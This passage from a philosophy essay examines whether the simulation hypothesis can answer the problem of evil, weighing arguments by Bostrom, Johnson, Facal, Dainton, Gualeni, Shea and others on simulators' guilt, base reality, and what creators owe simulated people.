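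Bostrom discusses such a ban only briefly. He doubts that creating a human race is wrong, since we usually think it very good that humanity exists. Advanced civilizations would also have to be able to enforce the ban. He told Tierney that posthumans might well have moral prohibitions against simulating people, but that immoral things still happen. Peter Jenkins, who wrote a paper on historical simulations, expects a future society to overcome any ethical and legal obstacles.

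Bostrom's point about enforcement is much stronger than his point about value. We can be glad that humanity exists and still think it wrong to make a world with childhood cancer when we could leave the cancer out. But Bostrom doesn't need everyone to agree that running simulations is permissible, because a few exceptions are enough. He applies the same reasoning to Harris's argument, in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, that civilizations will abstain out of self-interest because their own simulators might shut them down for running simulations. Bostrom comments that most people like us could still be simulated if even a tiny fraction of civilizations, or a few of their members, accepted the risk.

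### Suffering as evidence against simulators

In *The Problem of Evil and the Simulation Hypothesis*, Facal (2024) applies the problem of evil to simulators. They would know almost everything that happens in their simulation and could change almost anything in it. If they were also good, they would not fill it with pointless suffering. So if Facal can show that simulators would probably be good, the suffering around us is evidence that we are not simulated.

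Facal argues that only a highly cooperative civilization could build such simulations, and that cooperation requires concern for others. He thinks this concern tends to spread to outsiders over time. His evidence from our history includes the abolition of slavery and judicial torture, votes for women, falling murder rates and growing concern for animals. A civilization far older than ours would probably have come to care about simulated people too.

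This is some reason to expect decent simulators, but it relies on one species, and mostly on its last few centuries. Facal accepts that there can be setbacks. A larger problem is that his conclusion is about what a typical civilization would do, and a few atypical ones could produce most of the simulated people.

Johnson considers the possibility that one malevolent person runs our simulation, and replies that simulating a whole universe would take more resources than one person is likely to have. But earlier in the paper he allows that simulators could leave out whatever nobody is observing. If Bostrom is even roughly right about how much computing power simulations need, a rich individual in a posthuman civilization could run a great many of them.

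Another objection is that the simulators may be unable to intervene in our world once it is running. Facal replies that decent simulators would program it to stop automatically if the suffering became unbearable. He acknowledges that we cannot know whether we have reached that limit. Or perhaps the simulators use us to learn something valuable, such as how to prevent a pandemic in their own world. Facal answers that they could have used simulated people who feel nothing. That would work for some research, but perhaps not if they wanted to know how conscious people behave.

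Facal's more general reply is that each of these stories adds details to the simulation hypothesis and so makes it less probable, though he says he cannot tell by how much. Bostrom's formula gives a rough way to estimate the drop. Suppose again that there are 100 simulated populations for every original one, but that 99 of them live in kind worlds without disasters. We know that we don't live in one of those. If original populations all suffer from disasters as we do, one simulated population like ours remains for each original, and the chance that we are simulated falls from 99% to 50%. If instead a tenth of simulated populations lived with disasters, it would fall only to about 91%. So Facal's argument can greatly lower the probability that we are simulated, but it makes a simulation improbable only if nearly all simulated people live in kinder worlds than ours.

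### Does Facal's argument undercut Johnson's?

Facal suggests that Johnson, Dainton and other defenders of the simulation solution may be "taking the problem backwards". We are surer that there is suffering than that we live in a simulation, so he thinks we should start from the suffering and ask whether it makes a simulation less likely. This is a fair objection to anyone who assumes a simulation to explain evil, but Johnson starts with natural disasters and what theists say they know about God, and arrives at the simulation hypothesis only at the end.

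Facal ends by asking whether it is more likely that cruel people run our simulation or that we don't live in one. An atheist can easily accept that we don't live in one, since there is no reason to expect an undesigned universe to be free of suffering. But for most theists, if we don't live in a simulation, God designed our universe. If suffering is evidence against simulators who are probably decent, it should be stronger evidence against a designer who is certainly perfect, unless God has reasons or rights that simulators lack. So Johnson's theist cannot use Facal's argument to argue that God, rather than a simulator, designed our universe.

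Suffering does more damage to Johnson's ranking of the alternatives. It makes decent simulators less likely but counts much less against an indifferent spirit, and it is what we would expect from demons. In the invented example, if taking suffering into account cut the weight of the simulation hypothesis from 0.20 to 0.05 and left its rivals at a combined 0.05, the theist's confidence that we are simulated would drop from 80% to 50%. She would still have no reason to think that God designed our universe, but she would have much less reason to favor simulators over the other possible designers.

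## The moral argument: who is to blame, and may anyone create such a world

Blaming simulators for earthquakes clears God only if God was right to let the simulators act. Theists who accept the free will theodicy can say he was, for the same reason he was right to let murderers act. In their view, creatures' choices would not be serious if God cancelled all the bad ones.

The simulation solution can therefore be no more convincing than the free will theodicy. Someone who thinks God should have stopped Hitler will also think God should have stopped the simulators. Johnson rejects the theodicy and expects theists to find the result embarrassing.

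### Dainton's defense

Dainton thinks the solution deserves to be taken seriously. He illustrates it with Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail*, in which machines run virtual hells where billions of conscious minds suffer. He suggests that every world with a lot of natural evil may be virtual and made by someone other than God. Asking why our world has so much suffering and disease would then be like asking why the *Grand Theft Auto* video games have so much violence, since in both cases the designers put it there.

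The video game analogy explains well where disasters come from. It is less helpful about blame, because the characters in *Grand Theft Auto* are only pictures of people and can't be hurt, whereas the simulators would have harmed conscious people.

Dainton answers the objection that computers cannot be conscious by describing other ways to make an artificial world. Neural implants might feed a false environment to a living brain. He imagines a child in the early 22nd century who, as a history lesson, spends a few hours as an ordinary person of our time and remembers nothing of her real life until the lesson ends. Even people who believe in immaterial souls can accept that implants might work, since they usually agree that the brain affects the soul. A civilization might also build a physical world, perhaps a tiny one, and hide the truth from everyone in it, as the producers do to the hero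 of *The Truman Show*.

These alternatives make the solution available to more theists, but Bostrom's argument supports them less well. He expects there to be many simulated people because computers could run them with few resources, and building planets may take far more. Dainton thinks the theist doesn't need much help from Bostrom. If she is certain that God exists and has no better explanation of natural evil, she should be almost certain that her world is artificial, even if she would otherwise doubt that anyone makes many such worlds. This is close to Johnson's reasoning, and she can resist it in the same ways, by appealing to a hidden reason or to another designer.

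Dainton also considers whether the solution undermines itself, because if our world is a kind of fiction, we may have no reason to trust its scriptures. He answers that a simulation can copy base reality closely, so the main events of the Bible could have happened there too, and that God can reveal himself to simulated people directly. He finds a precedent in Basilides, a second-century Gnostic. Basilides taught that lesser beings had made 365 heavens, of which our world was the lowest, and that God took pity on us and sent Christ to free us from its makers.

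A God who can reach into the simulation to comfort us can also stop a tsunami. The theist has to say that God allows tsunamis for the same reason he allows murders, which is to respect the free will of those responsible. That is harder to believe when the simulators made their choice long ago, unless their freedom requires God to leave all the consequences alone.

We might also doubt that a good God would make simulation technology possible. Dainton points out that the laws of our own world already permit technologies that cause enormous suffering. He adds that most simulated people may have lives well worth living, and they would never have existed if God had ruled the technology out. This is a reasonable answer if God could only allow simulated minds or prevent them, but he may have had a better option. If the right computation produces consciousness, presumably God made the world that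 way, and he could have made one in which simulated people could feel joy but not agony. The simulators could still have chosen to treat them well or badly.

### Who designed the simulators' world?

The simulators' own past poses a more serious problem. Bostrom's argument is about ancestor simulations, and if our simulators copied their history faithfully, their ancestors also died in earthquakes and of the plague. Their world may also have been a simulation of its designers' past, but the chain of simulations has to end at base reality. If every simulation is a faithful copy, base reality had disasters like ours, and God designed it.

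The theist could look for another reason why God allowed disasters in base reality, such as giving people opportunities for courage, or leaving the world in the care of angels who neglected it. But a reason that works there would presumably work for our world too, and then she would not need simulators to explain our disasters.

Dainton accepts that base reality must contain far less natural evil than our world, but allows that it might contain a little to help people build character. He leaves open how a world could be so much safer yet otherwise resemble ours. God might have used the same laws with carefully chosen starting conditions, slightly different laws, or occasional interventions too subtle to notice. Dainton also wonders whether human world-makers are running our world to answer this question.

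If base reality is that safe, someone had to invent natural disasters. Historians replaying their own past would have an innocent reason to include the plague, because it happened, but simulators from a world without childhood cancer would have no such reason to add it. They would have to be crueler or more careless than Bostrom's simulators, or be running a very different kind of experiment.

But the theist needs only one such inventor. Suppose one civilization in base reality made a world with earthquakes, and that world's inhabitants survived long enough to build computers and simulate their own history. The people in those simulations might do the same. Nearly all the resulting worlds would be ancestor simulations, and we could be in any of them. So the regress does not refute the simulation solution, but it does weaken the support the solution gets from Bostrom, who reasons from what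 people with a past like ours might do. The theist also needs some idea of what people from a much safer world would do, and we have little evidence about that.

The small amount of natural evil that Dainton allows in base reality is also a problem. If even one infant there dies of a disease so that others can become braver, the theist has to defend the same reason for suffering that seemed too weak to explain our own disasters.

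### Why the simulators have to be guilty

If the simulators did nothing wrong, our earthquakes are still natural evil, and the free will theodicy does not obviously apply to them. So a theist who wants to clear God of blame this way needs the simulators to be guilty.

The simulators could be malicious, though a sadist with complete control could have made our world much worse. Recklessness seems a better explanation. They may have suspected that we would be conscious and run the program anyway, because they wanted the results and did not care enough to check. That would be clearly wrong, and it would explain why our suffering is so haphazard.

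The hardest case for the theist is one in which the simulators had no idea that we could feel anything. Defenders of the simulation solution can say that anyone able to build such detailed people must have known there was some chance they could feel. But if the simulators really didn't know, God's silence is difficult to explain. Respect for freedom may be a reason not to stop someone who is determined to do wrong, but it doesn't justify failing to tell a well-meaning programmer that her characters are in pain, because a warning would have left her just as free.

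One kind of innocent simulator would help clear God of blame. In Dainton's history lesson, the person who suffers in the simulated world comes from outside it. If she was an adult who chose to go in, knowing what it would be like, perhaps nobody wronged her, and God had no more reason to stop her than to stop a mountaineer. But this clears God only if everyone who appears to suffer here, including infants and animals, either agreed to come or feels nothing, which is hard to believe of a child with cancer.

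Simulators might be responsible for human acts such as murder, as well as for disasters. Dainton notes that in some simulations the program would determine what people do, although they would feel that they were choosing freely. Saad (2023), in *Simulations and Catastrophic Risks*, finds it somewhat plausible that if we are simulated, we are less likely to have the freedom that responsibility requires. He concludes that God would then be less likely to punish us in an afterlife, but the simulators might still do so.

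### Cruelty or callous disregard

Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Let's hope we're not living in a simulation*, asks what we could infer about our simulators from the world they made if we did not assume in advance that they were good. Since the world is full of apparently unnecessary suffering, either they cannot prevent it or they prefer not to. He is not trying to absolve God of blame for that suffering.

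If the simulators cannot intervene in the world they created, Johnson calls them pathetic, because they could not even give Hitler a heart attack, which nobody would have recognized as a miracle. He thinks it more likely that people able to create a world could also adjust it, and that they let us suffer because they are scientists who see us as lab animals, artists who want to make a shocking work, or an adolescent who enjoys our wars. He asks, "What kind of ethics review board approves of this experiment?"

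Johnson concludes that a simulated world would be morally worse than an undesigned one with the same suffering, just as it is worse for a child to die through murder or neglect than in an accident nobody could have foreseen. This seems right, and it is awkward for the theist, because to defend God's goodness in this way she has to believe that every death from disease is more like a killing than an accident. She may reply that she could never have seen these deaths as accidents, since God designed our world if simulators did not, but she can hardly present the simulation solution as comforting.

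Schwitzgebel's inference is weaker if the simulators had a good reason we don't know about. He grants that someone who already knew that a perfectly good and all-powerful God existed might be justified in believing that all our suffering serves a purpose. We don't have that kind of knowledge about simulators, so we have less reason to give them the benefit of the doubt, but Schwitzgebel is still judging their experiment without knowing its purpose.

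### Are lives worth living a sufficient excuse?

The pseudonymous blogger Philosophy Bear defends the simulators through an imagined conversation. A simulated person complains that her simulator has treated her badly, and the simulator asks whether she would prefer never to have existed. The person says no, but objects that the simulator could have made things much better. The simulator replies that she was given a limited computing budget for a particular project and would lose it if she used it for blissful lives, so the choice was between this life and none. The simulator adds that she has made sure every life in the simulation is worth living, perhaps by simulating the most miserable people only sketchily or by giving them an afterlife.

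This is a version of the non-identity problem, which philosophers usually credit to Derek Parfit. It is hard to say how an act wrongs someone if she is glad to be alive and would not have existed without it. But the same defense would also excuse a couple who had a child in order to sell him into servitude, provided that his life was barely worth living, and we would still think that they had wronged him. Once someone exists, the people who created her owe her more than a life barely worth living.

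Philosophy Bear also considers a weaker standard, which requires only that humanity as a whole have more good than bad. This is even less convincing, because an infant who drowns in a tsunami gets nothing from other people's happy lives.

An afterlife would help more, if simulators could provide a good one. Shea (2017), in *The Problem of Evil in Virtual Worlds*, doubts that human creators could. Unending pleasure would probably not satisfy people who want to do things and care about one another, and building a further world to suit each of them would lead to an unsustainable number of worlds. The number might not be much of an obstacle for a civilization with computers as powerful as Bostrom expects. But we usually think that compensating someone for a harm doesn't make it permissible to inflict it.

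Facal discusses Bostrom's suggestion that much of the suffering may never have happened, because simulators might have given us false memories of pain. Facal replies that remembering pain can itself be painful, and that it is hard to see why simulators would want to give us such memories. The suggestion also doesn't account for pain that someone is feeling now.

If any of these defenses excused the simulators, the theist would have to ask whether it also excused God. Limited computing power could not excuse God, because he has no such limit. But if a creator owes its creatures only a life worth living, God could have designed our world himself without wronging anyone.

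### Creators with and without control

In *A Theodicy for Artificial Universes*, Gualeni (2021) assumes that a civilization with very advanced technology would probably be morally advanced too, and would care about any being with interests of its own, whatever it was made of. He bases this on our growing concern about how to treat artificial beings. He sets aside evil or deranged creators because he finds that explanation of our suffering "rather sterile and hopeless", which is a reason not to write about them but doesn't make them less likely.

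Johnson compares creating simulated people to having children. Parents also bring someone into existence without her consent, knowing that she will suffer. But they choose very little about their child and almost nothing about the world she will live in, whereas a programmer may design both. Creators are more responsible for what happens when they have more control over it.

In the first of Gualeni's two cases, the creators cannot fully predict or control their simulation. He thinks they might then be good people who did not expect what happened. Ours could be their first simulation, or the first in which beings who matter morally evolved. They might now be horrified but unable to switch it off, because that would be like genocide. Or they might have computed our whole history at once, with time existing only for those inside it, so that we had already suffered by the time they could look.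 They might also have known the risks and expected to learn something valuable enough to justify them.

A first attempt excuses creators only if they then stop, and if they all stop, we are unlikely to be simulated. Bostrom gets his large numbers of simulated people from civilizations that keep running simulations. Suppose instead that 1% of civilizations mature, 1% of those run a simulation, and each is so appalled that it never runs another. On Bostrom's formula, only about one in 10,000 people like us would be simulated.

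In the other case, the creators have full control and can edit the simulation, including our memories, whenever they like. Gualeni thinks good creators would then remove our suffering, even after the fact, so that to us it had never happened. Since we do suffer, he concludes that creators who are both good and in full control probably did not make our world, unless they left it running by mistake and forgot about it.

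His conclusion is plausible, but editing out suffering afterwards would not excuse anyone. Good creators in full control would have to prevent it. If a surgeon operates without anesthetic and then gives the patient a drug that erases the memory, the patient was still in agony. Gualeni seems to recognize this when he discusses the history computed all at once. He says that changing it afterwards would only create a different simulation and would not alter what we had experienced.

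### What a human programmer could say

We may face these questions as creators. In 2023 Saad put the chance that large simulations containing conscious minds will become feasible at about 60%, if technological progress does not halt in the next century. If they do become feasible, he sees a 40% chance that people will run thousands of them without believing that anyone inside is conscious. Together, these guesses give about a 24% chance that we will do by accident what the simulators may have done to us. He gives only a 5% chance that humans will enforce a universal ban if such simulations are feasible.

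A programmer could not excuse herself the way skeptical theists excuse God. They believe God is perfectly good and knows more than they do, so they can say he may have reasons for allowing suffering that they don't understand. A programmer cannot justify her own choice with reasons she doesn't understand, so unless she can say why the suffering was necessary, she was wrong to cause it.

Shea considers some of the other excuses. He imagines a user who wants to live in a virtual world because she could make a real difference there. For her, the world is worth entering only if its inhabitants suffer and need her help. Shea asks whether she could justify creating it by appealing to their freedom. She could not predict what they would choose, so nobody can blame her, as some critics blame God, for failing to choose people who would always freely do right. But she could have made them less violent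 or given them a more peaceful society, and their freedom would not explain why she gave them diseases.

Regular laws of nature are a better excuse, because people cannot make plans in a world where anything might happen next. And if a programmer with a finite computer suspended the laws whenever they were about to hurt someone, the inhabitants would eventually notice. But Shea points out that the programmer could leave out some germs and predators and limit how fast animals reproduce, without making any exceptions to the laws. Cutter and Swenson claim that evolution leads to scarcity unless someone manages it, but this would not excuse the programmer either, since she could manage it.

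The creator of a simulated world would also owe its people some way to find out that they are simulated. Shea compares hiding this from them to parents deceiving their grown children about their genetic history. Dainton is less worried about deception, because simulated people who share a world are right about a great deal. They really do have neighbors, and they agree that there is a table in the room. That seems a good reason to think their lives are not illusions, but it does not give anyone the right to keep such an important fact from them.

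Shea concludes that excuses of this kind could justify a little suffering, but not a world like ours. He allows that a more important purpose might, such as research that would benefit many others. Saad gives the example of simulating many versions of the 21st century and counting how often a nuclear war breaks out, to estimate how likely one is. If the simulated people were conscious, each of those wars could kill billions of them. But Saad also notes that we can learn from a simulation how to recover from a nuclear winter whether or not anyone in it is conscious. In such cases, the programmer has no excuse for including people who can suffer, and if she isn't sure whether her simulated people can, she has a strong reason to find out before she starts.

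Philosophy Bear adds a more selfish reason to be careful. If we are simulated, our simulators may well have values like ours, so our willingness to mistreat simulated people would be evidence that they are willing to mistreat us. Under evidential decision theory, we should choose the act that would be the best news about how things will turn out, so this evidence is a reason not to mistreat simulated people. It is not a reason under the rival causal theory, because our decision cannot change what our simulators are already like.
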